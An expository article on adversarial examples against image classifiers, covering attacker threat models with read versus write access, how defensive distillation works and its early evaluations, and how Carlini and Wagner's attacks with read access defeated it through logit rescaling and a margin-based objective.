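# Attacks on defended neural networks when the attacker can read or change the model

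## Adversarial perturbations and what an attacker can do to a model

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in neural networks that classify images, where Szegedy and colleagues described it in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an early follow-up, summarises their findings. On some sets of photographs, the changes were too small for the eye to notice, and an example made against one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data. This second property, called transfer, can let an attacker fool a model they cannot inspect.

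The practical concern is an attacker with something to gain, such as a malware author who wants a malicious file to pass as harmless. Researchers have proposed many defences, including defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, but few have lasted. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) complain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most proposed defences soon turn out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. Passing a test shows only that a defence works against the attacker in that test, so an evaluation needs to describe the attacker as carefully as the defence.

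### The classifier and its gradient

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use a notation that they took over from the inventors of defensive distillation. An image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. The network first computes a raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, Z(x). The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

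F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. (Usage varies: Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, give the name "logits" to the output of the softmax and call its input "prelogits".)

The weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the function F. Carlini and Wagner leave θ out of their formulas because the model in their work never changes. The omission is harmless for their purpose but becomes misleading once an attacker can change θ.

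The gradient of an output with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. During training, the developer holds the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce a loss, a number measuring how far the output is from the right answer. An attacker facing a fixed model instead changes the pixels, using the gradient with respect to them.

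### The smallest change that alters the label

The attacker's search is a constrained minimisation. Given a correctly labelled image x and a wrong class t, find the x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′) subject to C(x′) = t, with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1.

An attack of this form is targeted, since the attacker picks t in advance. An untargeted attack only requires that C(x′) differ from the correct label. Untargeted attacks are easier, and the difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, so a 90% success rate in two papers may refer to attacks of quite different difficulty. To account for the choice of target, Carlini and Wagner report three figures for each of their attacks: one for a random wrong class, one for the easiest and one for the hardest.

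Distance usually means one of three quantities. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel.

The L0, L2 and L∞ distances can disagree about which of two attacks is smaller, as an example with a three-pixel image shows. Let x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), and take a toy classifier whose "cat" logit exceeds its "dog" logit by 2x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.6. For this image the margin is 0.3, so the label is "cat". The gradient of the margin is (2, −2, 1), so darkening the first pixel, brightening the second and darkening the third all push the image towards "dog". An attacker who moves each pixel by 0.07 in these directions lowers the margin by 0.07 × (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.35, which flips the label. That change has an L0 distance of 3, an L2 distance of about 0.12 and an L∞ distance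 of 0.07. The attacker could instead darken only the first pixel by 0.16, which lowers the margin by 0.32 and also flips the label. This change has an L0 distance of 1, and its L2 and L∞ distances are both 0.16. The second attack is therefore smaller by L0 but larger by L2 and L∞. A defence that guarantees safety up to an L∞ distance of 0.1 covers only the first attack.

Moving every pixel by the same amount ε, each in the direction that the sign of its gradient indicates, is the fast gradient sign method:

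x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for target t at x)

A step of 0.07 might be visible in three pixels. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values whose small contributions add up, so the step per pixel can be smaller. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a photograph classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Even the crude single-step method works well on an undefended model. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* (systematization of knowledge, a type of survey), cite a digit classifier with near state-of-the-art accuracy that mislabelled 89.4% of the examples the method produced.

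The method is designed for speed, though, and seldom finds the smallest change. Real networks are also nonlinear, whereas the toy classifier is linear, so better attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each. Szegedy and colleagues included the constraint in the quantity they minimised, which was c times the squared L2 distance plus the loss for the target class. They then searched for the value of c that gave the closest adversarial example.

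Two standard definitions of robustness follow from this search. The first is the worst loss that any change within a fixed budget ε can cause. The second is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, averaged over many images. Carlini and colleagues note that both are usually intractable to compute exactly, so evaluators approximate them by running attacks. A successful attack puts an upper bound on robustness, but a failed one may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor. Many of the problems with published defences come from confusing these two explanations.

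None of the three distances matches human perception closely, and in some fields they hardly apply, because a malware author, for example, can change a file by any amount as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues defend the distances as a minimum standard, because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against the looser ones that real attackers make.

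### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one a security claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attack must also stay within the threat model to count as a break. If a defence is said to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in L2 distance, an attack that needs a distance of 3 helps researchers judge how useful the defence is, but does not break it.

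By convention, the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. The defender may still keep a small secret, comparable to a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

Research on adversarial examples limits what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Carlini and colleagues write that an unconstrained attacker could flip bits in the weights or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger. They place such attacks outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples because the attacks would trivially defeat any defence. This is a reasonable way to define a research problem, but it means that good results in this literature provide no information about how a defence would perform against an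 attacker who can write to the model.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists the usual labels for access as white-box, grey-box, black-box and no-box, which range from complete knowledge of the model to none. Unlike these labels, the table treats the power to change the model separately.

| Level of access | What the attacker can compute | What the attacker can change |
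|---|---|---|
| No access | Gradients of a substitute model trained on similar data, in the hope of transfer | The input only |
| Label queries (query access) | The target's label for any chosen input; from many labels, a rough estimate of the gradient or a better substitute | The input only |
| Score queries (query access) | The probability of each class, and a finer estimate of the gradient from how the probabilities move when the input changes slightly | The input only |
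| Reading the weights (read access) | Exact logits and gradients, offline and without limit | The input only |
| Editing the weights (write access) | With a readable copy, everything in the row above | Chosen weights of a finished model, and so the function that users receive |
| Retraining (write access) | The gradient with respect to the weights, on data of the attacker's choice | Potentially all the weights, through further training |
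| Controlling the training pipeline (write access) | Whatever the developer can compute | Data, labels, training code and the model that results, including any defence that training was to build in |

An attacker who can read the model can compute the gradient of the loss, while one who sees only scores or labels has to estimate it from the model's answers to queries. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks by this distinction. The attacks in the first four rows leave F unchanged, while those from the fifth row on can change it.

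The levels of access in these rows do not strictly build on one another. Someone who slips altered images into the training data may change the model without seeing its weights. Some services also return more than a prediction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, describes an interface that returns input gradients but hides the weights. Its users therefore get the gradients for which an attacker would want read access, without having that access.

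### Two meanings of "control"

Writers on this subject often say that an attacker "controls" a model, but they mean two different things. In most work on perturbations, the attacker has full knowledge of a fixed model and uses that knowledge to steer its output. Carlini and Wagner assume that the attacker has "complete access" to the network, meaning its architecture and all its parameters, but their attacker never changes the weights. They call the assumption of complete access conservative and realistic, partly because an attacker who can only query the network can train a substitute and transfer adversarial examples from it.

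Controlling a model can also mean having power over its parameters. Papernot and colleagues use both meanings in one survey. They write that an attacker who can completely subvert the mapping from inputs to outputs "can control the model", and give the example of a car that misreads a traffic sign and accelerates. Elsewhere in the survey, an attacker who tampers with the learning algorithm "controls the model itself". They do distinguish the two where it matters, saying that attackers at inference time, when the finished model is in use, can access the model's internals but not modify them.

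Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, settle the matter by giving the second meaning an entry of its own. For predictive systems such as classifiers they list six attacker capabilities:

- training data control, the power to insert or modify training samples;
- model control, the power over the parameters, whether by inserting a trigger or by sending malicious updates to a jointly trained model;
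- testing data control, the power to perturb the inputs of a deployed model;
- label limit, which records whether the attacker can also set the labels of training samples;
- source code control;
- query access.

A separate dimension describes the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Carlini and Wagner's attacker has white-box knowledge and testing data control, but no model control. Vassilev and colleagues add that access to the parameters may still be crucial to an attacker who cannot modify them, because it permits stronger white-box attacks.

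Other definitions do not make this separation. In 2018, Wei and colleagues defined an insider threat as white-box attack together with compromise from inside the organisation that provides the model. Their insider may know the architecture and the intermediate results of the computation, and may also manipulate the training process fully or in part, while their outsider can reach only the prediction interface. The study covers only attacks on finished models, so it offers no evidence about manipulation of training. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) likewise defines white-box access as internal access that may be "read" or "write".

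Suppose that a developer publishes a defended classifier F and two people attack it. The first reads the weights, follows the gradient and finds, for most test images, a misclassified image within the L∞ distance that the developer had declared safe. This is direct evidence against the defence. The second overwrites the weights so that the model labels any image with a yellow square in one corner as "dog". Users now receive a different function, and the attack provides no evidence about whether F had adversarial examples nearby. No way of training F could have prevented the swap, because an attacker who can overwrite every weight can discard whatever the training achieved. If both results are listed as successful white-box attacks, a reader will count two failures of the defence where there was one. The opposite mistake is worse. A developer whose model withstands the first attacker may announce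 that it is safe from insiders, when nobody has tested it against an insider who can change the weights.

The word "insider" is also ambiguous, because it describes an attacker's position without specifying what the attacker can do. *LeakBoost* (2026), which studies how to tell whether an image was in a model's training set, names insider access as one way to get the weights and gradients its attack needs, but its attacker only reads the model. An outsider may also have the weights, for instance by extracting them from a phone app. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who collude, avoids this ambiguity by recording the attacker's role, knowledge of the model and number of queries separately. An attacker who can change the weights may still lack other abilities. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the attacker, perhaps a malicious maintainer or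 someone who has taken over a publishing account, can read and rewrite a language model's whole weight file but cannot see any query the victim later sends it.

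## How defensive distillation works and what its first tests showed

Defensive distillation changes how a developer trains a classifier, but not the classifier's architecture. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They adapted it from plain distillation, a compression technique that trains a small network to imitate the output probabilities of a large one, so that the small network can run on a device such as a phone. In the defensive version, both networks are the same size because the purpose is to make the second one harder to fool. The finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one, and the main extra work is a second training run.

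Papernot and colleagues assume an attacker who makes targeted attacks using either the target network itself, with its architecture and weights, or an approximate copy made by querying it. They allow either because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. They leave tampering with the training process to future work, so their attacker has no write access. In their experiments, the attack computes its gradients on the defended network itself, so the results apply directly to an attacker with read access and only indirectly to one with a copy.

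### The training procedure

The procedure uses a variant of softmax that divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ(x)/T)

Here zᵢ(x) is the logit for class i. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures even out the probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at T = 20. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label does too.

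Training then takes four steps.

1. Train a first network F on the images and their ordinary labels, with the softmax at a temperature T well above 1.
2. Run F on every training image, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities it gives to each class. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network Fᵈ, with the same architecture, on the same images with the soft labels, again at temperature T.
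4. Discard F, set the temperature of Fᵈ to 1, and use Fᵈ to classify new images.

The two training runs minimise different losses. An ordinary ("hard") label is a vector Y(x) with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. With n training images, the first run looks for the weights that minimise

−(1/n) Σₓ Σᵢ Yᵢ(x) log Fᵢ(x)

Since Y(x) is zero everywhere except at the correct class y, this reduces to −(1/n) Σₓ log F_y(x), and the loss falls as long as the network becomes more certain of the correct class. The second run puts the first network's probabilities in place of the hard labels:

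−(1/n) Σₓ Σᵢ Fᵢ(x) log Fᵢᵈ(x)

With soft labels, every class contributes to the loss. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, the first network gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1. If the second network assigns 0.99 to 7 and 0.01 to 1, its loss under the hard label "7" is about 0.01, and raising the probability of 7 would lower it further. Under the soft label, the same output has a loss of 1.85. The soft-label loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the second network also assigns 0.6 and 0.4.

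### The case for a high temperature

Papernot and colleagues give two reasons why defensive distillation should help against adversarial examples. One is that soft labels carry extra information, such as the resemblance between some 7s and 1s, which keeps the second network from fitting the training data too tightly. They support this with a theorem from learning theory that a training method generalises if it fits its data well and is stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the result.

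Papernot and colleagues do not claim a proof, and the argument has gaps. The loss in the second run is smallest when Fᵈ equals F, so perfect training would reproduce the first network. They acknowledge this, and attribute any improvement to real training being imperfect and using finite data. The theorem also doesn't match the problem well, because generalisation concerns new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and an attacker can pick inputs that this distribution would almost never produce.

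Their other reason concerns the Jacobian, the table of gradients of every class probability with respect to every pixel. If these gradients are small, a small change to a pixel should have little effect on the output. Write g for the denominator of the softmax, Σₗ exp(zₗ/T). Differentiating exp(zᵢ/T)/g with the quotient rule brings out a factor 1/T from each exponent, and collecting terms gives

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

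Papernot and colleagues conclude that raising T "for fixed values of the logits" shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, because each entry has a factor of 1/T and T also divides the logits inside the exponentials.

Even with fixed logits, a higher temperature does not always reduce the gradient. With two classes, the gradient becomes (1/T) · F₁ · F₂ times the difference between the two logit gradients. If the logits differ by 10, the factor (1/T) · F₁ · F₂ is about 0.00005 at T = 1, 0.02 at T = 5 and 0.0025 at T = 100. The gradient is smallest at T = 1 because a very confident softmax is almost flat. A higher temperature reduces the gradient only where the network was not very confident to begin with.

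The larger difficulty is that training does not hold the logits fixed. A network trained at temperature T can learn larger logits that cancel the division, and Carlini and Wagner later measured this growth. The finished classifier also runs at T = 1, where the factor 1/T has no effect. Papernot and colleagues knew this second point, but their intuition was that training at a high temperature builds the lower sensitivity into the weights, which stay the same when the temperature drops. They left the "further formal analysis" they said "is needed" to future work. So the theory did not cover the network that users would receive, and the case for the defence depended on experiments.

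### The saliency-map attack

The experiments used an attack from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) that keeps the number of changed pixels (the L0 distance) small. The attacker needs the network's architecture and weights but not its training data.

The attack starts from the Jacobian. For a target class t and a pixel i, let α be the gradient of the target's output with respect to i, and β the sum of the gradients of all the other outputs. Brightening the pixel helps the attacker if α is positive and β is negative, because it raises the target's output and lowers the total of the others. The saliency map gives such a pixel the score α · |β| and every other pixel a score of zero.

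Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs. Suppose one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each fails on its own, but their sums, α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, meet both conditions. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the network outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit. It never changes a pixel twice, so it cannot undo a poor early choice.

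The attack could change at most 14.5% of the 784 pixels in a digit image, which allowed 56 rounds of two pixels each, or 112 pixels. On an undefended digit classifier it succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues also checked the limit with human participants, who correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered images and about 90% of images with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed. Above that level, they identified 71%. People can therefore usually still read a digit changed within the limit, though the changes can be obvious.

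### Success rates on digits and photographs

The distillation experiments used two standard image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Papernot and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on each. Without the defence, these networks correctly classified 99.51% of the test images in MNIST and 80.95% of those in CIFAR-10.

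For each network, the researchers picked 100 test images at random and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 targeted attempts. The attack could change at most 112 features per image. A feature is a pixel on MNIST and one colour component of a pixel on CIFAR-10, so the limit was about 14.3% of an image's features on MNIST and 3.6% on CIFAR-10. They repeated the test at nine temperatures.

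| Training temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

On MNIST, a success rate of 0.45% means that about 4 of the 900 attempts worked. The differences between temperatures of 20 and above amount to a few attempts and probably mean little. The CIFAR-10 figures are slightly uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 89.9% for the undefended network and 16.76% for T = 20. Neither problem affects the overall result, a very large fall in the success of this attack.

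Distillation at T = 1, which uses soft labels but no raised temperature, gave almost no protection. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018), a later study of variants of the same attack, also found that it had minimal effect. Papernot and colleagues would expect this, because at T = 1 the first network's probabilities are nearly as sharp as hard labels. By their account, the benefit levels off once the probabilities are almost uniform and cannot get any softer. The CIFAR-10 network's highest class probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, close to the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes.

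They also tried a simpler kind of soft label, which gives 0.9 to the correct class and the same small value to every other class. The attack still succeeded in 86% of attempts on an MNIST network trained this way, and they concluded that the information about how classes resemble one another must protect the distilled network. That does not quite follow, because the distilled network also differed from this one in training temperature, unless they trained both at a high temperature, which they do not mention. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to vary the labels and the temperature independently.

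Defensive distillation reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. At T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. At every temperature tested, any loss was under 1.28 percentage points on MNIST and under 1.37 on CIFAR-10.

One further result fits badly with Papernot and colleagues' argument that hard labels make a network overconfident and soft labels correct this. The average probability that the finished CIFAR-10 network gave to its answer, counting wrong answers as zero, rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since the network was right on 81.39% of the images at T = 20, it must have given its correct answers an average probability of more than 99%. Papernot and colleagues present the rise in confidence as a benefit, but it also means that the finished network's softmax was nearly flat around most images.

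### Smaller gradients

Papernot and colleagues measured this flatness on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average size of the gradients exceeded 0.001 for 4,763 images without distillation, but for only 172 after distillation at T = 100. The number of images with average gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 to 7,908. They described the overall reduction as a factor of more than 10³⁰ and took it as evidence that the defence had made the classifier smoother.

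A temperature of 100 supplies a factor of only 1/100 in the Jacobian, so the derivation cannot explain a reduction by a factor of 10³⁰, and something else must have flattened the output. The values are also suspiciously small. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest positive number stored at full precision is about 10⁻³⁸, so for most images the computer could barely represent the gradient that the attack was supposed to follow.

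Even an accurately computed small gradient is weak evidence of robustness. It describes how the output responds to an extremely small step, not how far away the nearest wrong label is. A function can be almost flat around an image and then change abruptly a short distance away. Papernot and colleagues criticise an earlier defence that penalises large gradients during training for constraining the network only very close to the training examples, but the same objection applies to their own measurements.

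### The number of changed features

Papernot and colleagues also measured robustness more directly, as the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. They estimated this distance by running the saliency-map attack on all 10,000 test images in each dataset and counting how many features it changed to reach the easiest of the nine wrong classes.

On MNIST, distillation raised the estimate from 1.55% of the features to 14.08%, or from about 12 pixels to about 110. On CIFAR-10, it raised the estimate from 0.39% to 2.57%. These increases, of roughly 800% and 560%, are among the paper's main results.

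These estimates, however, are only upper bounds on the true minimum, as is any figure obtained by running an attack. Where the attack changed 110 pixels, a different set of 20 might also have worked. The saliency-map attack is far from exhaustive because it picks the pair of pixels that looks best in each round and never reverses a choice.

An upper bound can still be used to compare two networks if the attack overshoots the minimum by the same proportion on both. Suppose the attack needs s₁ times the true minimum on the undefended network and s₂ times the true minimum on the distilled one. The measured ninefold rise on MNIST is then the rise in the true minimum multiplied by s₂/s₁. It could mean that adversarial examples became nine times more distant, or that their distance stayed the same and s₂/s₁ is nine. The result is consistent with both explanations, and defensive distillation might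 increase s₂ because it reduces the gradients the attack depends on.

The MNIST average of 14.08% is also very close to the attack's limit of 112 of 784 pixels, or 14.29%. At T = 100, more than 99% of the targeted attempts in the main experiment failed, so the average probably reflects mostly the point at which the attack stopped.

Later work shows that such bounds can be loose. Carlini and Wagner compared the saliency-map attack with a stronger L0 attack of their own on an undefended MNIST network with the same architecture. For the easiest wrong class, two versions of the saliency-map attack changed 17 and 20 pixels on average, and the stronger attack changed 8.5. For a random wrong class, the two versions changed 45 and 56 pixels, and the stronger attack changed 16. The "minimum" was therefore too high by a factor of 2 to 3.5, even on a network with no defence.

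Strong attacks also miss the minimum distance, though by less. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification, which can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image. By narrowing that distance step by step, they found the true minimum for some images on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The verifier finished in 38 of 90 cases under the L∞ distance, and in those cases the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack were on average about 12% farther away than necessary. In some cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because the attack had followed the gradient to a local minimum. This verification is too slow for networks much larger than a few hundred neurons, so most published defences have only an upper bound on the minimum distance.

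### The follow-up with the fast gradient sign method

The saliency-map attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. Distillation might still have failed against an attack that changes every pixel slightly, and Papernot and colleagues left this question for future work. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported such a test, using the fast gradient sign method, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*.

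*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derives that method by treating the network as if it were linear. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have an average size m, moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight changes the score by ε · m · n. For a truly linear two-class model, this is the most damaging change possible within the L∞ budget. A softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the MNIST images altered this way at ε = 0.25.

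Papernot and McDaniel repeated the 2015 MNIST set-up and made one adversarial example from each of the 10,000 test images, with ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded against the undefended network for 88.03% of the images. Its success rate fell as the training temperature rose, to below 1.5% at T = 100. They concluded that distillation mitigates both kinds of attack.

The test was much larger than the first one, but it added less independent evidence than it might seem. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the single-step method at random wrong classes on their undefended MNIST network, it succeeded for only 42% of images, while a version that takes several smaller steps succeeded for all of them. Because the single-step method often fails even without a defence, its failure against a defended network is weak evidence that the defence works.

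The result is also odd because the method uses only the sign of each gradient, so dividing all the gradients by 10³⁰ should make no difference unless they become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. A zero gradient has no sign to follow, so the method leaves the image unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found that this was happening on distilled networks, but the method still failed after they corrected for the rounding, and they could not explain why.

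The saliency-map results depended on a similar detail. The original attack takes its gradients from the logits, because Papernot and colleagues had found that the softmax produces extreme gradient values that make the saliency map less accurate. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) report learning from the authors that the test on distilled networks had used the softmax output instead. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, every softmax version failed against networks distilled at T = 100, while every logit version fooled them. Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the original logit version also failed, so the choice of output may not have decided the result in every set-up.

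Both attacks in these first tests predated the defence. Papernot and colleagues considered an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, only in their discussion. They wrote that existing attacks were already designed to be approximately optimal against any model, and that it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about the distillation could exploit it. They therefore did not expect the defence to start an arms race. Neither the 2015 paper nor the July 2016 report tested that expectation by trying to build an adaptive attack.

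## How attackers who can read the model defeat distillation

In July and August 2016, less than a year after the defence appeared, Carlini and Wagner published two attacks on defensive distillation. Both require read access to the model but don't change it. Carlini and Wagner showed that distilled networks still had adversarial examples, at distances not much greater than in undistilled networks. Training at a high temperature had mainly stopped the existing attacks from finding them.

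### Logit growth and the vanishing gradient

During training, a distilled network can learn larger logits to cancel the division by T. Carlini and Wagner measured this growth on MNIST by summing the absolute values of each image's logits. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, an 83-fold increase. The growth can fall further short of T. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) found logits about 15 times larger at T = 30 on a two-digit version of MNIST.

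When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, the softmax no longer divides the logits by a large number, but the logits are still large. Suppose an ordinary network gives an image logits of 4, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The top probability, F₁, changes with its own logit at a rate of F₁(1 − F₁), or about 0.06, which an attack can easily use.

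Multiplying the logits by 100 makes them 400, 100 and 0. The second class's probability becomes e⁻³⁰⁰, and the rate falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰. To get the gradient with respect to the pixels, the attacker multiplies rates like this one by the gradients of the logits. The logit gradients are also 100 times larger, but the product is still far below 10⁻⁴⁵, roughly the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so the computer stores a zero. If the attacker divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, they return to 4, 1 and 0, and the gradient is usable again.

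A network that differed from the original only in the scale of its logits would give every image the same label, so it would have exactly the same adversarial examples. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) makes this point for classifiers in general. The growth in logits also explains the enormous drop in gradient size that Papernot and colleagues measured.

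Katzir and Elovici also tested whether the soft labels mattered. They trained a single network on ordinary labels at a high temperature, then used it at temperature 1. They report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 this network was about as accurate and as resistant to attacks as a distilled one, but they give no figures. If they are right, the apparent protection came from the change of temperature, and the soft labels contributed little.

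### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attack but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that their own defence does this, writing that it destroys the gradients attacks rely on instead of reducing the model's error.

One way to tell masking from robustness is to remove the limit on how much an attack can change the input. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 3, so an attack that still fails must be faulty.

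Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, applied this check to a distilled MNIST network. They used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and moves the image back within the L∞ budget whenever a step exceeds it. When they computed gradients from the softmax, the network still classified 95% of 100 test images correctly under attack. The same attack without a budget failed on all ten images they tried. When they computed gradients from the logits instead, accuracy under attack fell to 1%.

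Their paper gives the budget as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another. The difference matters for the 1%, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same grey, and no classifier can then tell them apart. But a budget of 0.5 would make the original 95% even clearer evidence of a broken attack.

### The July 2016 attack

Carlini and Wagner first fixed the saliency-map attack. Its softmax version fails on distilled networks because the gradients vanish, but that doesn't explain why the logit version also failed in their tests.

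Carlini and Wagner blame the way the logit version of the attack weighs the classes. If the lowest logit rises from −100 to −90, the probability of its class stays practically zero, but if the highest logit falls from 10 to 0, the output can change greatly. The attack treats both changes as equally important. It will therefore reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger.

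That explanation is incomplete. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies the attack's two quantities, α and β, by 100. This changes neither their signs nor the ranking of the pixel pairs, so the attack would make the same choices. Distillation must also have changed the network in some other way, or some implementation detail must have mattered. This may be why the later study of saliency-map variants found that the logit versions did fool distilled networks.

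The repaired attack takes its gradients from the softmax, but divides the logits by the training temperature first:

F̂(x) = softmax(Z(x)/T)

It also replaces the product of α and |β| with the difference α − β, and it considers one pixel at a time instead of pairs, which makes the search hundreds of times faster. In each round it picks the pixel p with the highest value of

2 · ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

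The probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero and the second term disappears. The attack therefore just picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

The attacker divides by T only in their own calculation. The deployed network keeps its weights and temperature of 1, and it assigns the same label as F̂ to every image. An attacker who edits a private copy still has only read access to the deployed network.

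Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the attack got 96.4% of images classified as the attacker's chosen class and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. It also worked at the other temperatures from 1 to 100. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Taken at face value, these figures would mean distillation made the network easier to fool.

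Carlini and Wagner warn that this is "not an entirely fair comparison", because they changed the attack to succeed more often against distilled networks. Comparing the best saliency-map result on each kind of network is more informative. The original attack succeeded in about 96% of attempts on an undefended MNIST network, and the repaired attack did equally well on a distilled one. Because the two networks were trained separately, these figures support the claim that distillation gave no clear protection, but they are not precise enough to rank the two networks.

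### The August 2016 attack

The July attack was a repair for one defence. In August, Carlini and Wagner presented a more general attack. For an image x and a target class t, the L2 version looks for the change δ that

minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, f measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. With κ = 0, f is positive when another class has a higher logit than the target and zero otherwise.

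The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search barely changes the image and never reaches the target class, and if it is too large, the search reaches the target class but changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the examples it found were further from the original images. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works.

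The margin κ controls how confidently the network must choose the target class. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 20 above the next highest. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to find the adversarial examples closest to the original inputs, and higher values to make examples that transfer to other models.

This objective does not saturate because it bypasses the softmax. For the earlier logits of 400, 100 and 0, with the second class as the target, f is 300, and its gradient is +1 with respect to the leading logit and −1 with respect to the target's. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, f is 3 and the gradients are the same. If one network is a copy of the other with logits 100 times larger, making c 100 times smaller gives the same minimisation problem. The attacker can find this value by searching over c, without knowing T.

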